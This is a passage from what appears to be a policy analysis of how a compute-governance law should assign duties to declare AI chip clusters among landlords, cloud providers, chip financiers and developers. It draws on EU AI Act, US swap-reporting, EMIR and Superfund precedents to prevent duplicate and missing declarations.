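i2Coalition pointed out that a company selling computing through a reseller may have no reason to hold the final customer's contact or payment details, because the reseller collects the money. Resellers also guard their customer lists, and would suffer commercially if they had to share them with their suppliers.

Suppose B rents a reseller the 30,000 chips that the AI developer doesn't use. If a compute law treated every reseller as a provider, as the January proposal did for US resellers, both B and the reseller would declare those chips, and the register would show 150,000 chips in a hall that holds 120,000. If only the reseller declared them, it might have to leave out the serial numbers, because B can swap one server for another.

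Under the definition of "operator" suggested earlier, B would declare the chips, because it decides which ones to install and can end the reseller's access to them. The reseller would have a duty to supply information about its customers. It could send their names straight to the authority, so that B never saw the list. This would be close to what i2Coalition asked for, a finer division of duties among the companies in the chain.

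In a longer chain, each reseller would name both its supplier and its customers, and the authority could trace the chips from B to the final user. A reseller abroad might ignore this duty. The January proposal addressed this by making the US supplier police its foreign resellers, but BSA replied that a supplier can't see enough to judge whether a reseller is making a good-faith effort. B could much more easily check whether the reseller had filed its list on time, and could suspend the service if it hadn't.

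The law would also have to specify where the chain ends. i2Coalition argued, for example, that a company that rents servers to run its own application is not a reseller. The same should apply to an AI developer that offers a chatbot on rented chips. The developer decides what the chips do, so the authority does not need a list of the chatbot's users.

### Small specialist providers

The argument that there are few cloud providers holds only if the threshold is high. At the low end, Commerce estimated that its January proposal would cover 25 providers. i2Coalition called this implausible and noted that Commerce had also started from about 1,800 telecommunications resellers when estimating the effect on small businesses. It said the closest industry category had more than 17,000 companies.

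Many of those companies have no AI chips, and the proposal also covered services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users. So probably far fewer than 17,000 have a cluster above the MIRI threshold. But the number could easily be higher than 25, because three eight-chip servers exceed the threshold.

Voci warned that small providers would have to set up compliance teams to identify their customers, and asked for duties that varied with a provider's size and risk. A hardware declaration would cost much less. A company with three servers would report one address, one chip model and 24 serial numbers, and update the form when something changed.

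Exempting small providers altogether would be risky. If 1,000 of them had 24 H100s each, 24,000 chips would be missing from the register. The law could instead require every operator above the threshold to file a short hardware form, and require only the larger ones to verify who their final users are and estimate each customer's compute.

### Bare-metal rental

A bare-metal provider should still have to declare a cluster because it controls the hardware, but what it has to report should reflect its limited view of the work. If a customer won't describe its work, the provider should be able to mark the workload as unknown and name the customer, so that the authority can ask the customer directly.

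Very long rentals are harder to classify. Suppose the developer takes all of A's machines for five years, chooses their replacements and has a contract that stops A from ending the rental early. A could argue that it can no longer "grant or withdraw access". The statute could prevent this by specifying that A meets that test if it has the right to cut off a customer that breaks the contract or the law.

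### Providers with ties to a developer

If a provider owns an AI developer, or belongs to one, the authority loses an independent check on how the chips are used, though the provider can still count them as well as any other. If the developer in the model case owned A, both accounts of the work on A's 60,000 chips would come from the same corporate group, and the authority would have an independent account only of the work on B's chips.

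Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at hyperscalers or in partnership with them. They argued that an AI company shouldn't be able to escape the rules by classifying its use as internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. A declaration's "customers" field should therefore include the provider's own AI teams and affiliated companies, even if they don't pay for the computing.

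The January proposal included an example in which a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for computing time. The investor must report the transaction if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. A compute law could likewise cover computing that a provider exchanges for shares or gives away.

The proposal's ownership test would be less useful because it counts only individuals as beneficial owners, so it would not reveal that a hyperscaler held 30% of a developer. A compute law would need a separate test for corporate ties, and the authority would have to check linked companies against outside records, such as the landlord's power data or the chipmaker's sales.

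### The case for the AI developer

Only the AI developer knows the purpose of a training run and, when the run is spread over several providers, its total size. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that developers may be able to split their work among providers to stay below a reporting threshold at each one.

Having the developer declare would also avoid some of the difficulties with customer data. BSA proposed that foreign customers report directly to the US government when they use more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 operations. Providers would only check that these customers had reported. The developer would disclose its own information, so the provider would not have to breach a contract or the Stored Communications Act. BSA's members would also avoid most of the work.

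The main objection to having the developer declare is that it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues noted that AI companies' own reports may not be reliable, because the companies have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing. A provider can also file a false report, but it usually gains less from hiding an unrelated customer's run. The provider's check in BSA's scheme would be stronger if the provider had to confirm the number of chips and the dates, not just that the customer had filed a report.

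### Why reporting a training run is not declaring a cluster

AI developers already have to report some models based on the compute used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. These rules have applied since August 2025.

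At the 34% utilisation assumed earlier, the developer in the model case would pass 10^25 operations on the fourth day of its run. Its notification would have to show that its AI model met the threshold, but the Act does not require it to list the chips' serial numbers or address.

The EU threshold would also miss many clusters that a treaty register has to include. At the same utilisation, a company could train one model on about 940 H100s for a year without reaching 10^25 operations. A company with 16 H100s, the MIRI threshold for a cluster, would need about 59 years to reach it.

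| | EU AI Act notification | US proposal of January 2024 | Register under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | The model's developer | The US cloud provider | The state, with facts from the declarant |
| Trigger | More than 10^25 operations to train one model | A foreign customer trains a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks | A cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Time limit | Two weeks | 15 days | 120 days, then updates at least every 90 days |
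| Location of the chips | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Chips that only run finished models | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Idle chips | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, wherever the developer trained them, whereas a treaty register should list chips by the country they are in. A developer could therefore have to notify Brussels of a training run in Texas, even though those chips belong on the American list. A run in Frankfurt might fall outside the Act if the developer never offered the model in the EU, but its chips would still belong on the German list.

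Training reports also leave out much of what people do with AI chips. Feldgoise and Dohmen questioned why the January proposal covered training but not the use of finished models, since an attacker can run an existing open-source model. A cluster used only to run finished models would never trigger a training report.

The AI Act offers a model for one part of a compute declaration. A developer could notify the authority of a large training run and list the identifiers of the clusters it used. The authority could then add up the work done across those sites. But the clusters would first need identifiers, so a separate filing would have to register them.

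### Short rentals, small customers and idle chips

If the developer had to declare the cluster, the company responsible would change with every rental. A's chips could have eight customers in a year if each stayed for 45 days. A customer could start and finish a run between two of the 90-day updates in the MIRI draft. The law could require a new declaration at the start of each rental, but A would still be the only company with a continuous record of the chips.

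Small customers would leave a larger gap. Suppose B rents its other 30,000 chips to 3,750 customers, each with one eight-chip server. If the threshold applied to each customer, none would have to declare, because none has more than 16 H100s. Lowering the threshold to include them would produce 3,750 forms about one company's hardware.

If those 30,000 chips were idle between rentals, they would have no customer, and under a law that relied on developers, nobody would have to declare them. An authority enforcing limits on AI training has good reason to care about them, because within hours they could complete a training run that the MIRI draft prohibits.

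It would be simpler for the provider to declare the hardware at all times and for developers to report only their use of it. If the provider declared chips only when no large customer was renting them, the duty would move back and forth between the two companies, and chips could disappear from the register at each change.

### Foreign developers with no local office

A developer can rent chips in a country where it has no staff, office or bank account. The authority there could fine the developer for failing to declare but might never collect the money. The authority does have power over the chips and the provider's business, which helps explain why the January proposal called for US providers to report on their foreign customers.

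The AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. A compute law could similarly require a developer to appoint a local representative before a large rental begins, and forbid the provider to switch on the machines until the developer has done so. Developers would then have a strong reason to comply, but the scheme would depend on the provider to enforce it.

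BSA suggested that developers report to their home governments, which would share the information with partner governments. That could work between treaty members, but it would fail if the developer's home country was outside the treaty or if the developer had incorporated in a country that required it to report little.

### Developers that run their own hardware

Most of these objections don't apply when a developer runs its own chips, because it has the serial numbers, knows the address and keeps the hardware between training runs. It should then declare the cluster because it meets the definition of an operator, not because it trains models.

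Meta, for example, develops AI models, and Heim and colleagues say it provides computing power mainly for internal use. In October 2025, Meta announced that a joint venture would own the buildings at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana and lease them to Meta. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital hold 80% of the venture. If Meta installs and runs the chips there, it will be the operator even though it doesn't own the buildings outright.

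A law that borrowed the January proposal's definition of a provider could miss a cluster whose owner uses all the chips itself, because the definition covers a service "offered to a consumer". It could miss a university laboratory's own servers for the same reason. Heim and colleagues avoided this problem by writing about "compute providers" instead of cloud companies, to include firms that mainly supply themselves.

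An AI developer that operates its own cluster and also rents chips elsewhere would declare its own cluster and supply facts about its use of the rented chips. The form for its own cluster should ask about both the hardware and the work run on it, because there is no separate cloud provider or customer to supply part of that information.

### What each filing would leave blank in the model hall

In the model case, the developer rents all its chips, so the register depends on who must declare. Cloud providers A and B would each declare 60,000 chips, while the developer would declare the 90,000 it rents. The table assumes that nobody else has a duty to supply missing facts.

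| Field | Missing if A and B declare | Missing if the developer declares |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Nothing | Possibly everything beyond the region |
| Power capacity | The total for the site | Everything |
| Chip model and count | Nothing | 30,000 of B's chips |
| Serial numbers | Nothing | Most or all of them |
| Network links | The far end of any link between A and B | Links that its own work doesn't use |
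| Chip owner | Nothing | Usually everything |
| Customers | Final users behind a reseller | B's other customers |
| Type of workload | Anything that A and B cannot infer | Work on the other 30,000 chips |
| Compute consumed | The total for a run that uses both providers | Compute on the other 30,000 chips |
| Purpose | Everything, unless customers disclose it | The purpose of other customers' work |

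The gaps in the providers' forms would mainly be in the fields about use. The authority would see those gaps and know to ask the developer, whose name would be on both forms. The developer's form would describe its own work well but omit a quarter of the chips in the hall, or 1,875 times the MIRI threshold, and the authority couldn't tell from the form that those chips existed.

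## Preventing duplicate and missing declarations

If all five companies in the model hall had to declare, the authority would count most of the chips several times. A drafter might still require this because any single declarant would leave some fields blank. By contrast, a law with a high threshold can produce no declaration at all.

### How 120,000 chips become 390,000

Suppose the law requires a declaration from anyone who owns, runs, houses or rents AI chips. The landlord declares 120,000 chips, cloud providers A and B declare 60,000 each, the developer declares 90,000 and the finance company declares 60,000. An official who adds up the five forms gets 390,000, more than three times the real number.

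Dividing the total by a standard factor wouldn't correct the overcount, which depends on who owns and rents the chips. Each of A's chips appears on four forms, while half of B's appear on three and the other half on two. If B sold its chips to a financier and leased them back, the total would rise to 450,000 even though the hardware hadn't changed.

An inflated total can also hide missing chips. Suppose chipmakers' records show that the country has bought 200,000 chips, and 80,000 of them are in another building that nobody has declared. If duplicate declarations raised the register's total to 390,000, comparing it with the chipmakers' records would not reveal a shortfall.

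### When nobody reaches the threshold

Suppose each company declares only if its own chips exceed 10^20 operations per second, the threshold in the US proposal of September 2024. Each H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a company would need roughly 101,000 of them to pass the threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic each chip is twice as fast, so about 50,500 would be enough.

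| Chips counted | 16-bit operations per second | 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| A's 60,000 | 5.9 × 10^19 | 1.19 × 10^20 |
| B's 60,000 | 5.9 × 10^19 | 1.19 × 10^20 |
| The developer's 90,000 | 8.9 × 10^19 | 1.78 × 10^20 |
| All 120,000 in the hall | 1.19 × 10^20 | 2.38 × 10^20 |

The choice of number format alone can turn a missing declaration into a duplicate one. At 16-bit speed, neither the providers nor the developer would file, although the hall as a whole is over the threshold. At 8-bit speed, all three would file, and so would the finance company, which owns as many chips as A runs. Their forms would then add up to 270,000 chips, even without the landlord.

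The wording in the Federal Register leans towards the 8-bit figure, because it refers to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" and counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. But it also specifies operations "for AI training", so a company that trained only in 16-bit arithmetic could argue for the lower figure. Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Under a note to the proposal, this counts as two operations. If A counted it as one, its 8-bit total would fall back to 5.9 × 10^19 and it would not file.

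Newer chips make the problem worse because they also offer 4-bit arithmetic. Assuming each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, it would take about 40,000 of the chips used in GB200 racks to reach the threshold at 16 bits, but only about 10,000 at 4 bits. US export controls avoid this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 by that measure at either 8 or 16 bits, so a compute law that used it would not need to specify a number format.

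The hall's total matters only if the law treats all the chips as one cluster. The MIRI draft would, because the chips share a building. The US proposal would only if a fast enough link joined A's machines to B's. If there were no such link and speed were measured at 16-bit precision, nobody would have had to file. Even with the link, A and B could each argue that they possessed only half of the cluster.

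A drafter can close that gap by applying the threshold to the whole cluster instead of to each company's share. If a cluster exceeds the threshold, everyone who operates part of it would then have to declare that part, however small. This works only if each operator can find out about the rest of the cluster, so A and B would each need to know about the link.

### Many small tenants in one building

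Under the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s, A and B would each have to declare, regardless of the hall's total. But small tenants could still go unregistered, such as the twenty in the earlier example who each have one eight-chip server.

On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, the tenants' 160 H100s would together reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in about 73 days. Someone who wanted to avoid the register could rent all twenty spaces, each under a different company name.

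Only the landlord deals with every tenant, so it has to add up their AI chips. Each tenant would need to tell the landlord how many it had brought in, and the law would have to require this, given the refusals in European data-centre reporting.

A tenant could also become subject to the duty because of what another tenant installs. Two tenants with eight chips each do not have to declare, because the duty applies only above 16 chips. When a third tenant installs its server, all three become part of a covered cluster. The landlord should therefore have to notify every tenant with AI chips when the total crosses the threshold, and the tenants should then have a short period, perhaps 14 days, to file.

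The law could instead make the landlord file one form for all the tenants, rather than have twenty filed separately, but the landlord would then be answerable for hardware it had never inspected. It seems better for the landlord to report the total and the tenants' names, and for each tenant to declare its own server. A tenant that didn't want its landlord to know its exact chip count could send the number straight to the authority, which would calculate the total. If a tenant refused to tell either, the landlord would report the refusal.

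### How chips lose their declarant

Chips can also be missing from a register when everyone involved knows that the cluster is large enough to declare. If the law doesn't rank the eligible parties, as is the case with the chemical-weapons regulations, each may assume that another has filed. Holding them all liable for a missing report, as EPA's toxic-release rules do, gives each a reason to check, but a cautious owner and operator might both file.

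Chips can go undeclared for several months during construction. B's 60,000 chips arrive in 7,500 servers, which would take 30 weeks to install at 250 a week. If B has to declare only once the contractors hand over a finished cluster, almost all of its chips could be in the hall, and many of them running tests, before anyone declares them. Under the MIRI draft's threshold, the duty to declare would have to begin with the third server, on the first day of deliveries.

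A sale can leave a cluster undeclared when the seller and the buyer file on different dates. Suppose B files its quarterly update at the end of March and sells the business to a new company, C, two days later. B tells the authority that it no longer operates the cluster, but C waits for the next update, at the end of June, so the 60,000 chips have no declarant for almost three months.

Insolvency is harder because there may be nobody left to file. If A went bankrupt in the United States, an automatic stay would stop most creditors from seizing its equipment, and the finance company might have to wait for a court before collecting the chips. Meanwhile, A's staff could leave while the machines stayed in the hall, possibly switched on. The statute needs to pass the duty to declare to whoever runs A's affairs in bankruptcy, such as a court-appointed trustee, and then to the finance company when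 it takes the chips back.

### Four remedies

An order of precedence ranks the eligible parties and obliges the highest-ranked one to file. If the law ranked operators first, chip owners second and landlords third, A and B would file and the register would show 120,000 chips. But a lower-ranked party may stop paying attention. If A failed to file, the finance company could say it had no duty because A ranked above it.

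The law can instead split the declaration by field. The landlord reports the building and its power supply, A and B report their hardware, and the developer reports its use of the chips. Only A and B report chip counts, so the total is again 120,000. If A doesn't file, the authority will know that A's form is missing, because the landlord's form names A as a tenant. But officials have to combine several forms into one record, and each company has to describe the cluster in a way that lets officials match the forms.

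With matched filings, two parties report the same facts and the authority compares them. A and the finance company could both list the serial numbers of A's 60,000 chips. Comparing the lists would reveal an error or a lie, unless the two companies had agreed on a false list. B owns the chips it runs, so the authority could compare its filing only with the chipmaker's sales records, which would not prove that the chips were still in the hall.

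The fourth remedy makes one party responsible for the declaration and requires the others to supply information. A would file one declaration, and the finance company and the developer would have to give A the facts it lacked. The authority would have one company to contact and, if necessary, penalise.

| Remedy | If A files nothing | If A omits 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Order of precedence | Nobody else has to file | Nobody else has to check |
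| Split by field | The landlord's form names A | Other forms may not reveal it |
| Matched filings | The finance company's list has no partner | The two lists disagree |
| One declarant with information-supply duties | The suppliers may notice | The finance company may notice, if it sees the declaration |

All four would prevent the overcount, but some would reveal a missing filing better than others. Financial regulators have tried three of them for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.

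### The American ranking for swaps

In a swap, a common type of derivative, two parties agree to exchange payments, for instance a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. Both know the terms, so either could report the contract. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission makes just one of them responsible. Its rules appear in Title 17, Part 45 of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Section 45.8 ranks the parties:

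- A swap dealer reports if the other party is not one.
- If there is no dealer, a "major swap participant", the next regulated category, reports.
- If there is neither, a financial company reports ahead of a non-financial one.
- If both parties have the same rank, they must agree which of them will report.

There are exceptions. If neither party is a dealer, a major participant or a clearing house, and only one is a US person, that party reports the swap, regardless of the rest of the ranking. A clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, reports its own swaps.

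The party that doesn't report a swap must still tell the reporting party about any error within three business days of becoming aware of it. The reporting party must correct any error within seven business days of discovering it. Dealers must also compare their records with the reported data every 30 days, and smaller reporting parties must do so every quarter. Errors include swaps that nobody reported and swaps that the database still shows as open after they have ended.

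These duties would strengthen an order of precedence for clusters. If the finance company learned that A had left out 5,000 chips, it would have to tell A, and A couldn't later claim ignorance. But the American rule doesn't make the non-reporting party look for errors. A compute law could require the finance company to compare A's list each quarter with its own chip inventory, which it should have anyway.

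The parties to a swap are easier to rank than the companies involved in a cluster. Registration shows whether a company is a swap dealer, but whether a company operates a cluster depends on its contracts and on who chooses the chips. The authority could reduce this uncertainty by registering operators and telling their landlords and financiers which companies are registered.

The rule for equals would also work badly in the model hall. If the developer joined its machines at A and B, the two providers would operate one cluster between them and have the same rank. The American rule requires equals to agree on who reports, but names no reporter if they fail to. Parties to a swap are already negotiating a contract, whereas A and B are competitors that may have no contract with each other. It would be simpler for each provider to declare its own half.

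A system with one report per contract also produces little evidence of missing reports. If the reporting party forgets to report a swap, no second report exposes the omission, so the American rules produce no matching rate to compare with the European rates.

### Two reports for every trade in Europe

Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), the EU has generally required both parties to a derivatives trade to report it. Each report goes to a trade repository, a company that stores the data for regulators. The repositories first try to pair the two reports, using an identifier for the trade and codes for the parties, and then check whether the details match.

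For years, many derivatives reports failed to match. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* gives the first official rate, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) released after a freedom-of-information request. According to a later summary of an ESMA report by Cappitech, a reporting-software vendor, pairing rose from below 50% before Brexit to about 60%. For 2021, ESMA reported that around 5 million derivatives that should have had two reports remained unpaired.

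According to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), the share of unpaired reports fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to 10–12% at the end of 2025.

| Period | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years of EMIR reporting | Reports properly matched | 40% | FX Markets |
| Before Brexit | Reports paired | Below 50% | Cappitech |
| After Brexit | Reports paired | About 60% | Cappitech |
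| Mid-2024 | Reports unpaired | About 30% | ESMA |
| End of 2025 | Reports unpaired | 10–12% | ESMA |

The figures don't form a single series because pairing requires only that two reports be linked, while matching also requires their details to agree. A paired report can still be wrong, and so can a matched one if both parties report the same wrong figure.

The improvement since 2024 followed a reform that gave all repositories a common reporting format. ESMA also credits follow-up by regulators. In one exercise, it asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 companies about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases (65%). Penalties probably contributed little, since regulators across the EU issued two sanctions for reporting failures in 2024, with fines totalling €90,000.

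The reasons for the earlier failures apply closely to clusters. Cappitech lists parties that had not agreed to share a trade identifier, parties that reported too many or too few trades, and reports that misidentified the other party. A and the finance company could make the same three mistakes by using different names for the hall, disagreeing about whether spare chips count, or naming different subsidiaries.

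A mismatch also doesn't show which report is wrong. ESMA notes that it cannot attribute some discrepancies to one party in advance, so regulators may have to question both, sometimes in two countries. A compute authority could check more directly. If A declared 60,000 chips and the finance company listed 62,000, an inspector could visit the hall and count them.

A compute register would also be much smaller. With 1,000 clusters and the EU's recent rate of unpaired reports, officials would have a manageable 100 to 120 cases to investigate. But EMIR reporting began in 2014 and took more than a decade to reach that rate, whereas the MIRI draft gives states 120 days to submit their registers. The authority should therefore start by matching a few facts, such as address, chip model and count, and add others later. Similarly, according to Mondaq's *EMIR Reporting*, EU repositories began comparing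 a subset of the fields in April 2024 and added more in April 2026.

Two-sided reporting may not last. In July 2026, ESMA listed it, along with the work of reconciling the two reports, among the problems with EU transaction reporting. ESMA recommended a "report once" system that would combine three sets of reporting rules and let authorities share the data. A company would no longer have to report the same trade under several laws, but both parties to the trade might still have to report it.

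ESMA proposed changes to delegated reporting instead of moving directly to single-sided reporting, but Wilkes (2026), in *Lifeline keeps Europe's hopes afloat for single-sided reporting*, writes that the industry may still get the single-sided model it wants. The cost study behind ESMA's proposal found that the "report once" model would cut companies' annual reporting burden by 22–24%, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From ESMA's 2025 Report On Quality And Use Of Data*. That figure covers the whole model, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the second report or measure how many errors that report catches.

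### One liable firm and a client that supplies the rest

The EU had already moved away from two-sided reporting for small clients with a 2019 amendment, EMIR Refit. When a financial firm privately trades derivatives with a non-financial company whose positions are below certain thresholds, Article 9(1a) of EMIR makes the financial firm "solely responsible, and legally liable" for reporting on behalf of both parties.

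The firm is liable for the report as a whole, but the client must give it any details of the contract that it "cannot be reasonably expected to possess" and make sure those details are correct. ISDA's *EMIR Refit* (2020), a note from the derivatives industry's trade association, gives the example of the client's legal entity identifier, the standard code for a company in financial data. The client must maintain this code. The firm can copy it into a report but isn't responsible for keeping it valid.

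This is the closest existing model for a compute declaration by the cloud provider. The provider would be liable for the declaration. The developer would have to tell the provider the purpose of its training run, and the finance company would have to tell the provider about any change of ownership. Each would be responsible for the accuracy of what it supplied. Tenants of European data centres had no such duty.

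The EMIR wording would still need some changes. The parties could easily dispute what A could "reasonably be expected" to know, so a compute law should list the facts each party must supply. The article also sets no deadline for the client. If the developer is late, A should file on time, mark the field as missing and name the developer.

The relationship between the companies also differs from the one under EMIR, where the liable party is a financial firm and the party supplying the information is a client with small derivatives positions. In the model hall, the developer rents every chip A has, so A could be reluctant to press it for an answer. The developer must therefore owe its duty to the authority as well as to A, so that the authority can demand the missing facts directly.

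EMIR lets a client that has already invested in a reporting system keep reporting for itself if it tells the financial firm first. A similar option would suit a developer that didn't want A to learn the purpose of its work. But if the developer told only A and then failed to file, the authority might not notice. Responsibility for filing should therefore pass to the developer only when the authority has confirmed the change to both companies.

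Another part of Article 9 would be a useful model for dealing with chip owners that exist only on paper. When an investment fund is party to a privately traded derivative, the company that manages the fund is liable for reporting it, because funds often have no staff. If a subsidiary with no employees held title to A's chips, a compute law could likewise place the duty to supply information on the company that managed the subsidiary.

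Little published evidence shows how well Article 9(1a) has worked. Pairing rates improved after it took effect, but the reporting format and the regulators' follow-up also changed, and ESMA's figures do not separate the effects. The case for the model rests mainly on its logic, which is that one party is answerable for the filing and the other has a duty that a regulator can enforce.

### A number for each cluster

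Split and matched filings both depend on the authority knowing that two forms describe the same hardware. Names aren't enough to show this, because one site can have several, as the Abilene campus does. The cluster identifier solves the problem if every company uses the same identifier for a given cluster.

Swap reporting uses such a number. Under section 45.5 of the eCFR rules, an identifier of up to 52 characters combines the code of the company that created it with a code for the swap. That company must send the identifier to the other party, and both must use it in all their records and reports about the swap for as long as the swap exists, even if one sells its position to a third company.

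For clusters, the authority should issue the number itself. An operator could easily give one cluster two numbers, or fail to pass a number on, which was one of the causes of poor pairing in Europe. The number shouldn't contain a company's name or code, because the company may change while the hardware stays where it is.

The model hall might receive the site number 0417, with A's cluster numbered 0417-1 and B's 0417-2. The operator would have to give the number to its landlord, the chip owner and any customer with a duty to supply facts, and they would quote it in everything they sent to the authority. Even if all five companies declared chips, officials could sort the 390,000 declared chips by number. They would take A's and B's own figures as the count and use the rest as checks.

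The number can also prevent each company from assuming that another has filed. A finance company would be exempt from declaring only if it held a valid cluster number from the operator. If A could not provide one, the finance company would have to tell the authority within a few days. The landlord would have to do the same if a tenant it knew had AI chips could not provide a number. Neither would need to judge whether A's declaration was accurate.

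Some hardware changes should not affect the cluster's number. If B replaced its H100s over a year, the cluster would keep its number and B would update the list of serial numbers. If A's chips moved to another building, the authority would close the old number and issue a new one that referred back to it. If the developer linked the two clusters, the authority would open a third record for the combination and keep the first two records as its parts.

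### Rules for adding up and handing over

Companies could still escape a threshold by dividing chips among subsidiaries. A firm's 120,000 H100s can perform more than 10^20 16-bit operations per second, but if the firm splits them evenly between two subsidiaries, each subsidiary falls below that level. The law should count together all chips in the same building or network that belong to companies under common control.

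In a handover, the safest rule is that the old declarant remains responsible until the authority accepts the new declarant's filing. B would then have a reason to make sure that C filed, because B would otherwise remain liable for chips it no longer had. C would file under the existing number, so that the same chips could not be counted twice, for a total of 120,000.

The American swap rules contain two useful precedents. Under section 45.8, when a reporting party leaves a swap, one of the two current parties takes over the reporting. In most cases without a dealer, this is the newcomer unless the parties agree otherwise. Under section 45.10, a reporting party that moves its data to a different repository must give everyone concerned five business days' notice, then report the change to the old and new repositories on the same day, using the same identifier. Two treaty states could use this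 second procedure when chips cross a border, so that the chips leave one national register on the day they enter the other.

### The model case under one complete rule

A compute law could combine these remedies in six provisions:

1. The landlord registers the building, its power capacity and every tenant with AI chips, and reports any cable it installs between tenants.
2. Each operator declares its own chips if they belong to a cluster above the threshold, whoever operates the rest. Companies under common control count as one operator.
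3. Chip owners, resellers and large customers supply a listed set of facts within 14 days, either to the operator or in confidence to the authority. A customer that links machines at two operators must tell both.
4. Anyone with a duty to supply facts must obtain the cluster number from the operator, and must alert the authority if the operator has none.
5. The duty to declare begins when the chips arrive at the site. It stays with the old declarant until the authority accepts the new one's filing.
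6. If the operator is insolvent, the person running its affairs must declare. If there is no operator, the chip owner must. If neither files, the landlord must report that the chips are there.

With the MIRI draft's threshold, the ordinary filings for the hall would be as follows.

| Party | What it files or supplies | Chips added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Address, 160 megawatts of IT power, names of A and B | 0 |
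| Cloud provider A | Its hardware, serial numbers and direct customers | 60,000 |
| Cloud provider B | Its hardware, serial numbers and direct customers | 60,000 |
| Finance company | Proof of title and a list of A's serial numbers | 0 |
| AI developer | The purpose of its work and its total compute at both providers | 0 |

The total is 120,000. The authority can check A's serial numbers against the finance company's list. It can also check the developer's account of its work against A's and B's rental records. The landlord's power figure allows a rougher check.

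The hall has about 7 megawatts to spare, more than enough for a small tenant with one eight-chip server. Alone, the server would be below the threshold, but it shares a building with a covered cluster. So the landlord adds the tenant's name to the site record, the tenant files a one-page form, and the register shows 120,008 chips.

The developer then orders a fast link between its machines at A and B. The landlord reports the cable, and the developer tells both providers what it is for. A and B add the link to their declarations, and the authority opens a record for the combined cluster. The total doesn't change, but officials now know that up to 90,000 chips can work on one training run. When the run ends 45 days later and the landlord removes the cable, the authority closes the record.

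B then sells to C. B gives the 14 days' notice that the MIRI draft requires and remains the declarant. C files under number 0417-2 on the day it takes over, and B's duty ends when the authority accepts the filing. If C's form is incomplete, B remains liable while C corrects it.

Finally, A goes bankrupt. A court appoints a trustee, who becomes the declarant for 0417-1 even if A's engineers have left. When the court lets the finance company collect its chips, both it and the trustee give notice of the move. The finance company declares 60,000 chips at the warehouse, where it is now the operator by default, and the authority closes 0417-1 on the same day. If only 59,000 chips arrive, the authority can identify the missing 1,000 by serial number and ask the trustee and the finance company about them.

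## What contracts between the parties can and cannot shift

Once a statute names the declarant, the companies in the data hall will use contracts to try to divide the work, cost and blame among themselves. Cloud provider A, which must declare its 60,000 chips, might pay the landlord to prepare the form, charge the developer part of the cost, and require the finance company to send the serial numbers by a certain date. It might also want the landlord to take the blame if the form is wrong. The law treats these four terms differently.

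| What A wants to move | Can a contract move it? | Result in the model hall |
|---|---|---|
| The work of filing | Yes | The landlord fills in the form, but A is still the declarant |
| The cost | Yes | The developer pays a higher rent |
| The supply of information | Yes, if the other party agrees | The finance company owes A the serial numbers |
| Liability to the state | Only if the law allows it | The authority can pursue A whatever the contract provides |

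The first three concern only the companies that sign. Liability is different because A owes its declaration to the authority, which is not a party to the contract. Similarly, under contract law, a borrower can't transfer its debt to someone else unless the lender agrees. A taxpayer can hire an accountant to prepare a tax return, but the tax office will still pursue the taxpayer for the tax.

There is also a practical reason for the rule. If a contract could move liability, A could set up a subsidiary with no money and make it responsible for the declaration, and the subsidiary would be unable to pay any penalty the authority imposed.

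### The Superfund clause

One example is section 9607(e) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, part of the Superfund law on cleaning up contaminated sites. Under this section, no indemnity (a promise to reimburse someone for a loss) "or similar agreement or conveyance" can transfer liability from an owner, an operator or another liable person to anyone else. The parties may still insure or indemnify each other against that liability.

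Under the clause, the landlord of the model hall would agree to file for A and to indemnify it for any mistakes. If the landlord then left 5,000 chips off the form, the authority would pursue A, which couldn't use the contract as a defence. A would pay and then claim the money back from the landlord.

The two sentences seem to contradict each other, and some judges have thought they do. In *Indemnification agreements under CERCLA* (CERCLA is the Superfund law's formal name), Miller reports that most courts had enforced such indemnities but several had interpreted the clause as prohibiting them. Miller concludes that the clause prohibits a transfer of liability but lets the parties decide among themselves who will pay. A law firm's article on JD Supra describes the same general understanding, but adds that the effect of these agreements on claims by other private parties has been less clear.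 Such claims should be rare under a compute law, because a missing declaration mainly harms the state. The law can easily avoid the apparent contradiction by stating separately what the authority can do and what the companies can claim from each other.

The word "conveyance" covers a sale of the site. Superfund liability extends to anyone who owned or operated a facility when hazardous waste was disposed of there, so a later sale doesn't release them. A compute law needs the same rule for past filings. If B omits chips from its March update and sells its business to C in April, B should remain answerable for that update even though C is now the declarant.

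Companies can still change who the declarant is by changing the facts the legal test depends on. Under the definition of "operator" suggested earlier, the operator chooses the chips and can grant or withdraw access to them. If A really gives both powers to the developer, the developer legitimately becomes the operator. If the contract merely calls the developer "the operator" while A's staff still make the decisions, A remains the operator. The statute should therefore apply its test to what the companies do, regardless of the labels in their contracts.

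### Reassignment that a regulator accepts

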